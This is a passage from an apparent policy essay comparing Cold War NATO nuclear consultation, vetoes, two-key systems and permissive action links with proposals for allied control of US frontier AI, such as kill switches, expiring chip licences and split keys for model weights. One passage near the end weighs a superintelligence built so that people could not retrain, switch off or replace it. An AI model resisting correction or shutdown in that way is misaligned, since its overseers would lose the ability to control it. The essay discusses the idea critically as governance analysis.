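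Michaels cites the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, five months after the pledge, as a case where consultation in NATO did not happen. Kennedy never used a nuclear weapon, so he arguably kept to the letter of the guidelines. But a war would have put Europe in great danger, and its governments had no part in deciding how to handle the crisis.

### A committee small enough to work

McNamara's proposal of May 1965 led to a Special Committee of ten defence ministers, which first met in Paris that November. The committee created three working groups, on communications, the exchange of data and nuclear planning. McNamara chaired the planning group, whose other members were the defence ministers of Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey. They met four times between February and September 1966, in Washington, London, Paris and Rome. They discussed long-range strategic weapons first, then short-range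 "tactical" weapons meant for the battlefield, and finally worked out what a permanent arrangement should look like.

NATO adopted their recommendations in December 1966. For the first eighteen months, the seven seats on the new NPG went to the same five countries plus Canada and the Netherlands, with Greece due to take over Turkey's seat partway through. According to Walberque's *NATO's Nuclear Communiqués*, the group was kept small so that it would be simple, fast and effective. Until 1979, the NPG's decisions became official only after a larger committee, open to every ally, endorsed them.

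The rotation must have been frustrating for the countries waiting their turn, but it gave a few ministers enough time together to learn a difficult subject. McNamara and Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, had attended the four meetings of 1966 with their German, Italian and Turkish colleagues before the NPG first met.

### What ministers were shown

At that first meeting, in April 1967, McNamara led a discussion of strategic forces and missile defence. According to NATO's communiqué, the ministers reviewed how the Soviet threat had changed in the past year and the plans to counter it, and concluded that the forces and plans were adequate. McNamara also reported on American talks with Moscow about slowing the arms race. Healey then led a session on tactical weapons. Ministers from two countries with no nuclear weapons of their own led the other sessions, the Turkish minister on nuclear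 landmines and the German minister on the role of countries that hosted the weapons.

A good source on what the allies learned is a secret memo that William Rogers, the new secretary of state, sent to President Nixon in January 1969. *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (Rogers 1969) drew on three years of classified discussions among the ministers. Rogers was writing for the president, so he had little reason to flatter the allies.

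Rogers reported that no NPG study had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of its European stockpile without destroying most of Europe. In 1968 the ministers had studied what would happen if NATO used nuclear weapons first, and concluded that first use "is not necessarily in NATO's interest". They were still unwilling to give up the option publicly because they thought doing so would weaken deterrence.

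The discussions could change minds, as they did over nuclear landmines. These were small charges for blocking mountain passes and other invasion routes, and several governments liked them because NATO would explode them only on its own territory, which looked defensive. The mines would work best if used early, so some allies wanted the United States to authorise commanders in advance, but Washington refused. West Germany lost much of its enthusiasm after its officials examined how much of Germany the mines would destroy. If the group reached any consensus, Rogers wrote, it was that NATO could not count on early authorisation and needed plans that did not depend on it.

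In this case the Americans kept their position and the allies moved towards it, which fits the self-interested motive that Timothy Sayle attributes to McNamara. The allies benefited too, particularly the Germans, who became more cautious about a weapon that would have done terrible damage to their country.

Missile defence was a less encouraging case. In April 1967 the ministers agreed to keep the subject under review, but by the autumn Washington had decided to build Sentinel, a system to protect American cities. The NPG then agreed that a similar system for Europe was not in NATO's interest "under present circumstances". The British wanted the group to say that it never would be, but the Germans and Italians would not go that far. So the allies had a real debate about a European system, but it came after the United States had decided to build its own.

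### The 1969 guidelines

The NPG's most important early work was on when NATO should be the first to use tactical nuclear weapons. NATO had adopted the strategy of flexible response in May 1967, but the allies still disagreed about what it meant. European governments, whose towns these weapons would hit, mainly wanted to prevent a war and thought the best way was to threaten to use nuclear weapons early in any conflict. The Americans also cared about deterrence, but they wanted to be able to fight a war in Europe without it growing into a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. Rogers did not think anyone could completely resolve this disagreement.

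The Europeans pushed for written guidelines, while the United States urged careful study first. At a meeting in Bonn in October 1968, the NPG asked Britain and West Germany to prepare a draft. West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons, would therefore help write the rules for using American ones.

The work worried some British politicians. In the House of Commons in May 1969, the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked Healey whether West Germany might like the collaboration because it hoped for more control over nuclear weapons. Healey replied that no country without nuclear weapons would get control of any, and that the aim was a doctrine all the allies shared (Hansard, 1969). He also said that the NPG had done more about the problem of nuclear control in the alliance than anything before it. Healey was not a neutral judge, since he was a founding member of the group and his ministry was helping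 to write the guidelines.

NATO adopted the "Provisional Political Guidelines" later that year. According to Michaels, under them the first use of nuclear weapons was mainly a way to signal that the alliance was determined to resist, in the hope that the enemy would stop. This seems closer to the European view than to the American one. The year before, the United States had warned the group in a paper that even a demonstration shot might bring retaliation, and that the more obviously it was a demonstration, the less it would deter.

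Lutsch (2016), in *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO*, considers the guidelines a model of consultation. Lutsch, a historian of West German nuclear policy, thinks the compromise was a core part of Europe's confidence in American protection, especially in West Germany. He quotes Healey telling the NPG in private in 1969 that historians might wonder why countries on the front line were willing to leave vital decisions to those furthest from the fighting. Healey's answer was that they would accept this if they had thought the problem through in peacetime and agreed in principle on what to do.

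The guidelines' effect on American plans is harder to judge. Rogers had expected the British and German draft to differ only a little from American thinking. The guidelines also covered only the first use of nuclear weapons, and many allies had been reluctant to discuss what would happen next because they could see no good answer. In May 1986 the Federation of American Scientists, which was critical of NATO's nuclear posture, complained that the alliance's weapons and war plans still put operational flexibility ahead of political control, despite the guidelines. If that was right, seventeen years of agreed doctrine had only partly influenced the strike planners.

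### Who would be asked before a launch

The guidelines described what kind of nuclear use NATO might consider but did not settle how allies would take part in an actual decision. In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly involved, meaning those that supplied the warheads, those that would deliver them, and those whose territory NATO would use them on or from. Majnemer (2025) notes in *A Nuclear Veto?* that this fell short of a formal veto and that its practical meaning was unclear.

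That summer Manlio Brosio, who had succeeded Stikker as secretary general, sent governments a questionnaire asking how they thought consultation should work. Every member of the NPG replied except the United States. The others broadly agreed that governments should be able to give their views, that the secretary general should pass these on, and that the nuclear power would then decide. They did not expect unanimity. Even this was too definite for Washington, which preferred to promise consultation "whenever feasible" without committing itself to a procedure.

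British and Canadian representatives suggested that NATO's council should be able to veto a nuclear strike even after the president had released the weapons. American officials replied that an enemy could then paralyse the alliance by cutting a single line of communication. This is a serious objection, but internal American papers cited by Michaels show that officials also considered limiting consultation itself. They discussed letting NATO's commander in Europe, who is always an American, sound out Washington, without telling the allies, about using nuclear weapons. They thought they need not consult anyone about a formal request until the United States had tentatively decided to approve it. Rogers had warned Nixon that the allies might read continued American reluctance on procedures as unwillingness to let them share in vital decisions.

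Little changed over the next few years. In May 1974 Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting that consultation did not have a collective view as its objective, and that trying to develop one could get in the way. (Michaels calls him defence secretary, but he was still the American ambassador to NATO.)

Some allies had mixed feelings about a bigger role in nuclear decisions. In the mid-1950s, Danish officials worried that if voters knew Denmark could influence a decision, they would press the government hard to oppose any use of nuclear weapons. West German officials feared that long discussions would delay a nuclear response while the fighting moved deeper into Germany, and that giving every ally a veto would make the nuclear threat less believable. They preferred to consult the decision-makers directly, and reached separate consultation agreements with the United States in 1968 and Britain in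 1971.

NATO practised nuclear consultation in exercises. In one in 1975, commanders sent the allies warnings and requests for nuclear release, and the allies' representatives discussed them and passed their views to the United States and Britain. A mock cabinet in London instructed the British ambassador. But the messages travelled slowly, and the German ambassador complained that other countries had not sent senior people. In the Able Archer exercise of 1983, no political leaders took part. The officials who would have had to use the system in a war had little experience of it.

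In early 1983 the KGB told its station chiefs to watch for nuclear consultations within NATO as a sign of a coming attack, and Michaels finds that the Soviet description of the procedure was mostly accurate. Consulting fourteen governments in a crisis might therefore have made the Soviet leadership fear an attack.

On paper, the allies' position is now much stronger. According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, a nuclear mission needs explicit approval from the NPG as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Majnemer finds this promise puzzling because the United States resisted such a requirement during the Cold War. She also doubts that most allies could enforce it. Those that do not host the weapons could withhold refuelling aircraft or other conventional support, but American forces could do those jobs themselves. Host countries could obstruct a mission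 more effectively, but doing so would be a drastic step to take against an ally.

### Two surprises in 1973

In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war, which required them to consult each other immediately if a nuclear conflict seemed possible. Washington had discussed the draft with Britain but not with all of its other allies. Georg Leber, the West German defence minister, reported that many German officials thought the agreement obliged the two powers to talk before either used nuclear weapons. Such an obligation would have undermined NATO's strategy.

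Over the following weeks, American diplomats assured the allies that the Athens guidelines still applied, that the agreement did not ban the use of nuclear weapons, and that it would stop being binding in a war. These assurances were useful, but they came after the agreement was signed.

Four months later, on the night of 24 October, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that he might send troops to Egypt unilaterally. Henry Kissinger and a handful of other senior officials met at the White House and raised the readiness of American forces around the world, including nuclear forces and those stationed in Europe, to DEFCON 3. European governments learned about the alert after the order had gone out.

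By then the NPG had spent more than six years on the first use of tactical weapons, but that work did not help because the Athens pledge covered the use of nuclear weapons, not alerts. A full round of consultation was probably impossible in the few hours available. It would have been easy enough to telephone the main host governments before the order, but the allies had no agreed right to a call.

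### From the neutron bomb to the missiles of 1979

The neutron bomb caused a different kind of trouble, because Washington had consulted the allies for months. The warhead released more of its energy as radiation than a standard nuclear warhead, and NATO wanted it mainly to stop Soviet tanks. President Carter did not want to build it unless European governments agreed to host it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, went along with the plan despite strong opposition in his own party. In spring 1978, Carter changed his mind and put off production.

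Michel (2017), in *NATO as a "Nuclear Alliance"*, calls the decision abrupt and says that it shook NATO's solidarity. Schmidt had used up political support at home for a weapon that he then did not get. An ally that Washington had ignored could at least have blamed the Americans from the start. Consultation without commitment can therefore leave an ally worse off than no consultation if it has to take a public position before the leading power has decided.

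The allies had more success with missiles. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that could quickly hit targets across western Europe. Schmidt and others worried that the United States, now roughly equal with the Soviet Union in long-range weapons, might not risk its own cities to answer an SS-20 attack. In 1977 the NPG set up its High Level Group to study whether NATO needed new missiles of its own. The group recommended a modest number that could reach Soviet territory from western Europe.

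NATO adopted the plan in December 1979 after a debate that Michel calls contentious. The United States would station Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting the SS-20. It would also withdraw 1,000 older warheads, and in 1983 NPG ministers agreed to remove another 1,400. The talks collapsed at the end of 1983, the missiles arrived despite huge protests, and in 1987 the two powers signed a treaty eliminating this class of weapon on both sides.

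This is probably the best evidence that consultation can change a major American decision. According to Lutsch, Britain and West Germany pushed a reluctant American government to agree to the missiles. But consultation was not the only thing that helped them. Washington needed the consent of allied governments to base the missiles in their countries, and Carter needed to repair his reputation after the neutron bomb. Much of the political agreement also came from outside NATO, at a January 1979 meeting on Guadeloupe of the leaders of the United States, Britain, West Germany and France, which does not take part in the NPG. The High Level Group contributed by turning a general European worry into a specific plan that fifteen governments could argue about.

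Allies sometimes press the leading power to take more risk, although some people want them to have a say over American AI because they expect them to be a restraining influence. In the 1960s the NATO allies wanted to threaten nuclear use earlier than the Americans did, and in 1979 they wanted more missiles. Lutsch finds many examples of allies asking the United States to run greater risks than it thought necessary, which they did because they were closer to the danger. A middle power that feared Chinese or Russian cyberattacks might similarly press Washington to release a powerful model sooner than American officials thought safe.

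### Reykjavik

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Over two days they discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years and, at one point, all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Reagan would not accept Gorbachev's proposed limits on the American programme for missile defence in space.

If Reagan and Gorbachev had reached agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986, they would have abolished much of what NATO's strategy depended on, and no ally had a chance to object beforehand. Britain was in a particularly awkward position because it had arranged to buy Trident, an American ballistic missile, for its own submarines. Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David the next month and persuaded Reagan to publicly support NATO's nuclear deterrence and the Trident sale. So an ally did have some influence, but only after the summit and through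 a prime minister who got on unusually well with the president.

The allies did gain something at Reykjavik, where the two leaders made a lot of progress on removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe, the other half of the plan NATO had adopted in 1979. It is hard to know how far discussion in the NPG shaped Reagan's later positions, because NATO's papers from the late 1980s remain mostly closed.

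### Where the historians disagree

Scholars have judged the NPG partly on different periods and different tasks. Sayle's history ends with the group's creation in 1966, so it explains why Washington wanted the group better than how well the group worked. Helga Haftendorn's *NATO and the Nuclear Revolution* (1996) concentrates on 1966 and 1967, when the alliance faced a crisis of credibility, and treats the new arrangements as part of the solution. Buteux's *The Politics of Nuclear Consultation in NATO 1965-1980* (1983) covers both the neutron bomb and the 1979 missiles, and studies the group chiefly as a political means of managing problems that nuclear weapons had created for the alliance.

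Lutsch is the most positive. He argues from declassified files that the talks exposed real disagreements, but that the allies still learned from one another and reached a compromise. His commentary urges NATO to consult more, so he is likely to emphasise the good examples. Michaels is much more sceptical. He thinks NATO deliberately left the decision process vague to avoid quarrels in peacetime, and that authorising nuclear use in a real war would probably have been chaotic.

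Most of this difference arises because Lutsch mainly praises consultation on doctrine, while Michaels mainly criticises consultation on decisions in a war. The remaining question is whether agreement in advance is enough. Healey believed it was, but Michaels's evidence suggests that governments would have started arguing again as soon as a commander asked for permission to use nuclear weapons. No NATO commander has ever had to ask, so nobody can settle the question.

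The disagreement still affects policy. In a 2025 policy brief for the German think tank DGAP, Karl-Heinz Kamp recommends the Cold War guidelines and consultation rules as a basis for a new NATO strategy. The guidelines would be a good place to start, but the rules were much less settled than his recommendation suggests. Nearly a decade after NATO began studying how to communicate its intentions to an enemy, it still had no formal procedure.

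### The Korean copy

The US–South Korean Nuclear Consultative Group of April 2023 is the newest copy of the NPG, with officials in place of ministers. It first met in Seoul that July, on the day an American submarine armed with nuclear missiles visited Busan, the first such visit in about forty years.

The group got results fairly quickly. By the summer of 2024 it had produced joint guidelines on nuclear deterrence and operations, and the two countries had held their first exercise on combining South Korean conventional forces with American nuclear ones. NATO took nearly three years after creating the NPG to produce its first guidelines, although it had more governments to satisfy and no earlier model to copy.

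South Korea's government has described its gains generously. In April 2023 a senior presidential adviser said South Koreans would feel as if they were sharing American nuclear weapons. Within days, a White House official contradicted this, saying Washington did not regard the arrangement as nuclear sharing. Seoul had gained a part in planning and a promise of consultation, which was a real improvement.

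The group has also survived a change of government in both countries, but it did not meet between January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office, and December, when it held its fifth meeting. An AI body that depended on one administration's interest could lose momentum in the same way. There is no public evidence yet that the Korean group has changed an American decision, but it is young and has not faced a nuclear crisis.

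### Scoring the NPG

The five levels of say give a reasonably clear picture of the NPG's strengths:

| Level | What allies got | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Nothing from the NPG itself; nuclear sharing is a separate arrangement | Not its job |
| Information | Secret briefings on forces, threats and plans from 1967 onwards | Strong |
| Consultation | Serious debate on doctrine and new missiles, very little before alerts or summits | Strong on slow decisions, weak on fast ones |
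| Joint planning | British and German authors for the 1969 guidelines, allied officials in the High Level Group | Moderate |
| Consent | A promise on paper that most allies could not enforce | Weak |

The score for information is high partly because the allies knew so little in the 1950s that almost any briefing was an improvement. Allied governments today know much more about commercial AI models than European ministers once knew about American warheads, because anyone can buy access to most of the models. But the companies and the American government keep their plans for what comes next secret. A similar group for AI would have to brief ministers on those plans to be worth their time.

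### What an AI body could promise

If a consultative body for AI did as well as the NPG, it could offer allied ministers regular classified briefings and a few years of serious work on shared guidelines, with allied officials writing some of the drafts. The guidelines might cover when Washington should restrict a model, what evidence it should have, and how hospitals and banks in allied countries would keep running during the restriction. On decisions that needed allied territory or equipment, ministers could expect to influence the result, as NATO ministers did in 1979.

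A planning group could not promise allies a warning before every emergency order. In both the alert of October 1973 and the export order of June 2026, officials in Washington acted quickly on a danger they saw as their own responsibility, and the allies found out afterwards. The export order would probably have gone ahead even if a planning group had existed. The group might have shortened the 18 days without access if ministers had agreed beforehand on what Washington owed its allies after such an order and whom the allies should call.

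Washington would have to word any promise more carefully than NATO did at Athens. An agreement to consult on releasing models could easily leave out withdrawing them, just as the agreement on using nuclear weapons left out alerts. Washington should also say whether the promise covers its own deals with China, since American agreements or near-agreements with Moscow surprised allies in 1973 and 1986.

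Schmidt's experience suggests that allies consulted on an unpopular American plan should not defend it at home until Washington has committed itself to it. They might also ask for a published communiqué after each meeting. NATO defence ministers issued one after every NPG meeting from 1967 to 2007, and Walberque points out that these recorded key decisions on nuclear landmines and the use of tactical weapons. UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow* describes the June 2026 statement as the first since 2007. For almost two decades, parliaments had no regular statement from the ministers about what they had agreed. If an AI group met entirely in secret, voters would have no way to tell whether their government's advice had made any difference.

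## Do allied vetoes and physical locks last?

Britain once had the kind of power that supporters of shared control want for allies today. In August 1943 the United States promised not to use an atomic bomb against anyone without British consent, but the promise lasted less than four and a half years. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group has never given its members that much power.

### The Quebec veto

By 1943 British scientists had done much of the early work on the bomb, but only the United States could afford the factories. Roosevelt and Churchill merged their projects at a conference in Quebec. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed the two countries never to use the weapon against each other, not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent", and not to pass on information about it unless both agreed. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would set the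 work programme and allocate scarce materials. Churchill also gave up any claim to the industrial benefits of atomic energy after the war, beyond whatever the president thought fair.

Britain exercised its right once, on 4 July 1945, when Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee that his government consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. Nobody knows what the United States would have done if Britain had refused.

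Roosevelt and Churchill signed a further paper at Hyde Park in September 1944, promising that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments agreed to end it. When Wilson mentioned the paper in June 1945, nobody in Washington could find the American copy. It turned up many years later in the files of Roosevelt's naval aide. Whoever filed it apparently did not know that "Tube Alloys" was the code name for the bomb, and thought the paper concerned naval guns or boiler tubes.

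In November 1945 Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed another promise, of "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history by Arneson, describes how they soon disagreed about what it meant. Attlee wanted help building plutonium plants. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Attlee complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less willing to share information that would benefit Britain.

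### How Congress ended the sharing

In August 1946 Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act*, usually called the McMahon Act. It banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret data about making weapons or bomb material, in order to help a foreign nation, risked 20 years in prison. If the person also meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

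The Act made no exception for Britain. Only a later international agreement approved by the Senate or Congress could override it. The Quebec Agreement predated the Act and was a secret document signed by two people, and Congress's atomic energy committee did not learn of it until May 1947.

The Act stopped the sharing of secrets but left the veto in place, because it did not govern whom a president could bomb. When the committee learned of the veto, Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were particularly disturbed and urged the administration to get rid of it.

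### Trading away the veto

The administration did so in January 1948. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told the committee that the "embarrassing political provisions" had gone. He was at least as pleased about the uranium. Britain had about 3,200 tons in stock, and its negotiators had cabinet orders not to ship any of it. The Americans argued that no part of the Western world could feel secure if their bomb programme ran short of uranium. The British went home for new instructions, then agreed to run the stockpile down to what their own programme needed. The United States also got all the uranium the Belgian Congo would produce for two years.

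Britain gave up its veto and most of its spare uranium, probably its best bargaining asset, in the same deal. In exchange it got technical cooperation in nine areas, on terms that Lovett called "heavily loaded in our favor". According to Arneson, Washington then shared less than the British would have liked.

The three governments recorded all this in the minutes of a committee meeting and called it a *modus vivendi*, partly so that the Senate would not have to approve it. Margaret Thatcher later told Parliament that it was not a formal agreement between governments and had never been formally terminated (Hansard (1984)). The public could not object at the time because it did not know about the arrangement. In January 1951, an MP asked whether Britain, America and Canada were still equal partners in atomic energy. Attlee answered that the governments had agreed not to reveal their wartime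 arrangements, and that American legislation now governed many of these matters (Hansard (1951)).

Attlee had just tried to regain some of the lost right. At a press conference in November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman left the impression that he was considering using the bomb in China, and Attlee flew to Washington. Jessup (1950) noted in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that on 7 December Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better.

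Truman's promise lasted a day. American officials had prepared a paper advising him to make no commitment that restricted the United States, and on 8 December the two leaders approved a milder text, which expressed his desire to keep the prime minister informed. The Americans then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British kept it in their own files but removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington. On the five-level scale, Britain had gone from "consent" in 1943 to "information" in 1950.

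### Cooperation returns in 1958

In 1949 the United States offered to set aside American bombs for British use if Britain cut back its programme, but the British government did not think a first-class power should depend on others for such a weapon. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. In November 1957, five weeks after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, it successfully tested a hydrogen bomb.

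Washington now wanted British help, and British scientists had something to offer in return. Eisenhower had long thought the McMahon Act was a terrible law. Congress amended it, and in July 1958 the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that let them exchange nuclear materials, designs and information. They renewed the agreement repeatedly and extended it indefinitely in November 2024.

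Under the US Code, the president may approve this kind of sharing only while the other country makes "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security", and only if the risk is not unreasonable. The 1958 agreement has lasted much longer than the Quebec Agreement did, but it restored the sharing of information and materials without the general veto.

### Two keys for Thor

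The consent requirement returned that year for one group of weapons, the American Thor missiles. Thor had a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, so it could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England but not from the United States. Britain took 60 of them. Under the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) with Washington, British crews would operate the missiles, which would become British property, while the warheads stayed in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Both governments would have to agree before any launch.

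According to Hansard (1958), George Brown, Labour's defence spokesman, pointed out that Britain would have much less control over Thor than over its own bombers. Another Labour MP complained that Britain was supplying labour and money for purposes that only the Americans could decide. Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, replied that launching needed a "joint positive decision" by governments, not by commanders, but declined to go into details.

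The original plan was to store all the warheads at one American base, but getting the missiles ready would then have taken up to 57 hours. The two air forces instead kept the warheads with the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes, and required two keys for each launch. A British officer's key started the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could fire alone. During the Cuban missile crisis, the crews had 59 of the 60 missiles ready.

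Britain could veto the launch of its Thor missiles, but there were only 60 of them. If it had refused to turn its key in 1962, the United States could still have attacked with its bombers, submarines and long-range missiles. The Thor force disbanded in 1963, after the new long-range missiles had made it much less useful, so Britain's veto ended without anyone having to overrule it.

A broader arrangement has lasted longer. Since the early 1950s the American and British governments have agreed that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency is a matter for joint decision "in the light of circumstances" at the time. In June 1958 they agreed procedures for using American nuclear forces based in Britain and British forces that carried American warheads. Later presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed these procedures, according to *A matter of joint decision*. The governments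 have disagreed about what "joint decision" requires, and the commitment has never been tested in a nuclear war. The best evidence that it has practical effect comes from a conventional attack. In 1986 Reagan asked Thatcher before sending American bombers from British bases to attack Libya, and she agreed.

### Locks that only Washington could open

Countries worry when an ally holds a key to a weapon they supplied. By 1960 the United States had placed warheads across Europe, and sometimes only American guards stood between them and the host country's soldiers. U.S. officials feared that a host government might fall, especially in West Germany or Turkey, or that Soviet troops might capture the weapons.

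In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit electronic locks, called permissive action links, to all American nuclear weapons in Europe. Such a lock blocks a warhead's arming circuits until somebody enters a code. Early versions took four digits, while later ones took up to twelve and disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts. The work went slowly, partly because commanders feared that a faulty lock would disable a weapon in a crisis. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some short-range weapons still had no locks.

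The locks kept the weapons under American control wherever they were, because an ally that seized a warhead could not use it without codes from Washington. Allies could still refuse to fly the aircraft or launch the missile, so they kept their half of the two-key veto.

Physical possession of nuclear weapons can be worth little, as Ukraine found after the Soviet Union collapsed. It had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the electronic locks and the command system. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up. When American officials considered helping Pakistan with locks for its own weapons, Pakistan suspected that the devices might contain a switch that the United States could operate.

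### A fleet with mixed crews

The Multilateral Force was the most ambitious attempt to give allies a real share of American nuclear power. The Eisenhower administration suggested it in December 1960, and by 1963 American planners had settled on 25 surface ships that would carry 200 Polaris missiles. The participating countries would jointly own and pay for the fleet. Each ship's crew would come from at least three countries, so that no government could order a ship home and keep the missiles. As a trial, sailors from seven NATO navies served together on an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, in 1964 and 1965.

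The United States would have kept a veto over firing. In most versions each of the other main contributors would have had one too, though the governments never finished negotiating the formula. Some American officials hinted that Washington might reconsider its veto if Europe later became a political union. A veto would have let West Germany stop the fleet from firing but not make it fire. The 200 missiles would also have been a small part of the American force, and as with Thor, a German refusal would have left the president free to use all the others.

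The plan had too little support. France was hostile. Britain had already been promised Polaris missiles for its own submarines, and in 1964 it proposed a different fleet. Moscow objected to any German role, and many members of Congress disliked the idea of sharing ownership of warheads, which would have required a change in American law. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the plan. West Germany's government and, for a while, Johnson's own had wanted it most, and they settled for consultation through what became the NPG.

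### Kill switches and foreign data centres

Proposals for AI revive several of these devices. According to Forethought, the data centres in MacAskill's plan would have kill switches within reach of the leaders of every founding country, in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once it has AGI. Forethought also describes a version for allies outside any joint project, who would keep supplying chips in exchange for access to frontier models and could destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and mentions the alternative of putting the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

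The country that hosts the data centre can defeat a switch that needs a signal to shut the chips down by cutting the cable. A better design would give each chip a licence that expires after, say, 30 days. The chip would then stop unless it had received a new authorisation signed with the allies' keys. If the host cut the cable, the chips would stop when their licences expired, and the host would have to defeat the security of thousands of chips to keep them running.

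The plans also leave open who may use the kill switch. If any one of nine leaders could use it, a hacker or a reckless government could destroy an enormously expensive project. If six had to agree, an American government that wanted to break out of the arrangement would need to delay or persuade only three of the other eight. The allies would also have to believe that they would really use the switch, even though they would lose the model themselves and the world's strongest military power would regard the act as an attack.

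The technology for locking AI chips is immature. Operators can shut down their own machines remotely, but as of 2025 nobody sold frontier AI chips with a switch that a foreign government could control. Expiring licences existed as research proposals. Adding them in software would be fairly quick, but the owner could undo them fairly easily. Building them into the hardware would mean waiting for a new generation of chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, said publicly in August 2025 that its products had no kill switches and should not have them.

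Members of Congress have also pushed for more American control, proposing in May 2025 that exported American AI chips be required to have a way to confirm their location. If governments do get locks on chips, the first ones will probably give Washington control over chips in allied countries, much as the electronic locks of the 1960s gave it control over warheads there.

MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's computing capacity in data centres on allied soil. This needs no new technology, and American companies already run data centres in many allied countries. The host could cut the power, seize the building or refuse to let engineers in. But it would be in something like Ukraine's position if the operator in California controlled the passwords, software updates and encryption keys. An American company that received an export-control order could switch off its model in London as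 easily as in Virginia. The host would still have the chips and could run another model on them.

### Six of nine

MacAskill proposes, "if technically feasible", encrypting the project's model weights and giving each of the nine founders part of the key, so that six of them must cooperate to decrypt the weights. The usual method of splitting a key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses only school algebra.

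Suppose the project encrypts the weights with a secret number, *K*. A computer picks five more random numbers, *a₁* to *a₅*, and uses them to define a curve:

*f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵*

It gives the first founder the value *f(1)*, the second *f(2)*, and so on up to *f(9)*, and then erases *K* and the curve. The curve has six unknown numbers, so any six founders who pool their values have six equations and can work out *K*. Five founders have only five equations. Every possible value of *K* still fits what they know, so they have learned nothing about it. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

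Opening the weights takes parts from six of the nine founders, who can form 84 groups of six. The five English-speaking members would need Germany, Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands to join them. Any four founders, such as those four countries, could keep the weights locked by withholding their parts. If four founders lost their parts, nobody could open the weights again.

Of the 84 groups of six that could unlock the model, 28 do not include the United States. Six allies could therefore unlock it against American wishes, even though the plan's voting rules let Washington block any major decision. A fairly easy fix would be to encrypt the weights twice, give the United States one key outright, and split the other so that any five of the remaining eight founders could rebuild it. Unlocking would then need the United States and five allies, the same as passing a major decision among the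 founders.

Splitting a key among several people is mature technology. ICANN protects a backup of the internet's most important address-book key this way, and needs five of seven people to recover it. But an AI model has to be unlocked for use, because the chips need its weights in readable form, and someone who controls the building might then copy them. The weights are also readable throughout training, before there is a finished model to lock, so a dishonest host could keep a copy from the last day.

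Engineers have two partial ways to protect a model while it is in use. Recent commercially available AI chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor and prove to an outsider which software they are running, but they offer limited protection against an owner with physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, which Nvidia's protected mode works alongside. The host of a data centre could attach such equipment. Cryptographers can also run a model from separate parts without ever putting them together, but in 2025 this was still far too slow for a frontier model. A split key can therefore already protect a model in storage, but it is not yet a reliable way to protect a model in use from the government that hosts it.

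### A state that can train again

Even a perfect lock would control only the copies it was installed on. If the allies refused to unlock a model, the United States would still have the researchers, data and training methods to make another. The computing power needed would also keep falling, to about a ninth of the original amount after two years at the rate Scher and colleagues estimated. Unlike a bomb-maker, who needs more uranium or plutonium to replace a lost warhead, an AI developer mostly needs time on chips it already has.

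Forethought discusses whether a more radical lock would last: a superintelligence designed to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. It would bind Washington only if Americans could not retrain the system, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or send soldiers to destroy its data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which most Americans might think insane. The lock would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge who would win a civil war between the AI and everyone trying to stop it.

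Supporters of shared control have several replies. Kill switches would destroy the computers needed to train a replacement as well as the model. In MacAskill's plan the members also agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, and half of the project's data centres are abroad, so the United States would not have a rival programme ready to take over. Rebuilding would take months, during which the allies could withhold chips or prepare their defences. Breaking a lock would also be visible, whereas Truman could reinterpret "full and effective cooperation" in a telegram.

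These replies are reasonable if the project is a monopoly. They are much weaker in 2026, when several American companies have their own models and enormous data centres. A lock on one company's model would not restrict the others, just as Britain's key to the Thor missiles did not lock America's other nuclear weapons.

Forethought makes an optimistic case for the radical version. It argues that the United States could still protect itself and become as rich as it liked. The country would give up only the ability to conquer its friends, which is not an important American goal anyway, and in return other countries would cooperate and would not threaten its data centres. American leaders who see it this way would lose little by accepting the lock, but they are also the leaders whom allies have least reason to fear.

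### Why some rights held

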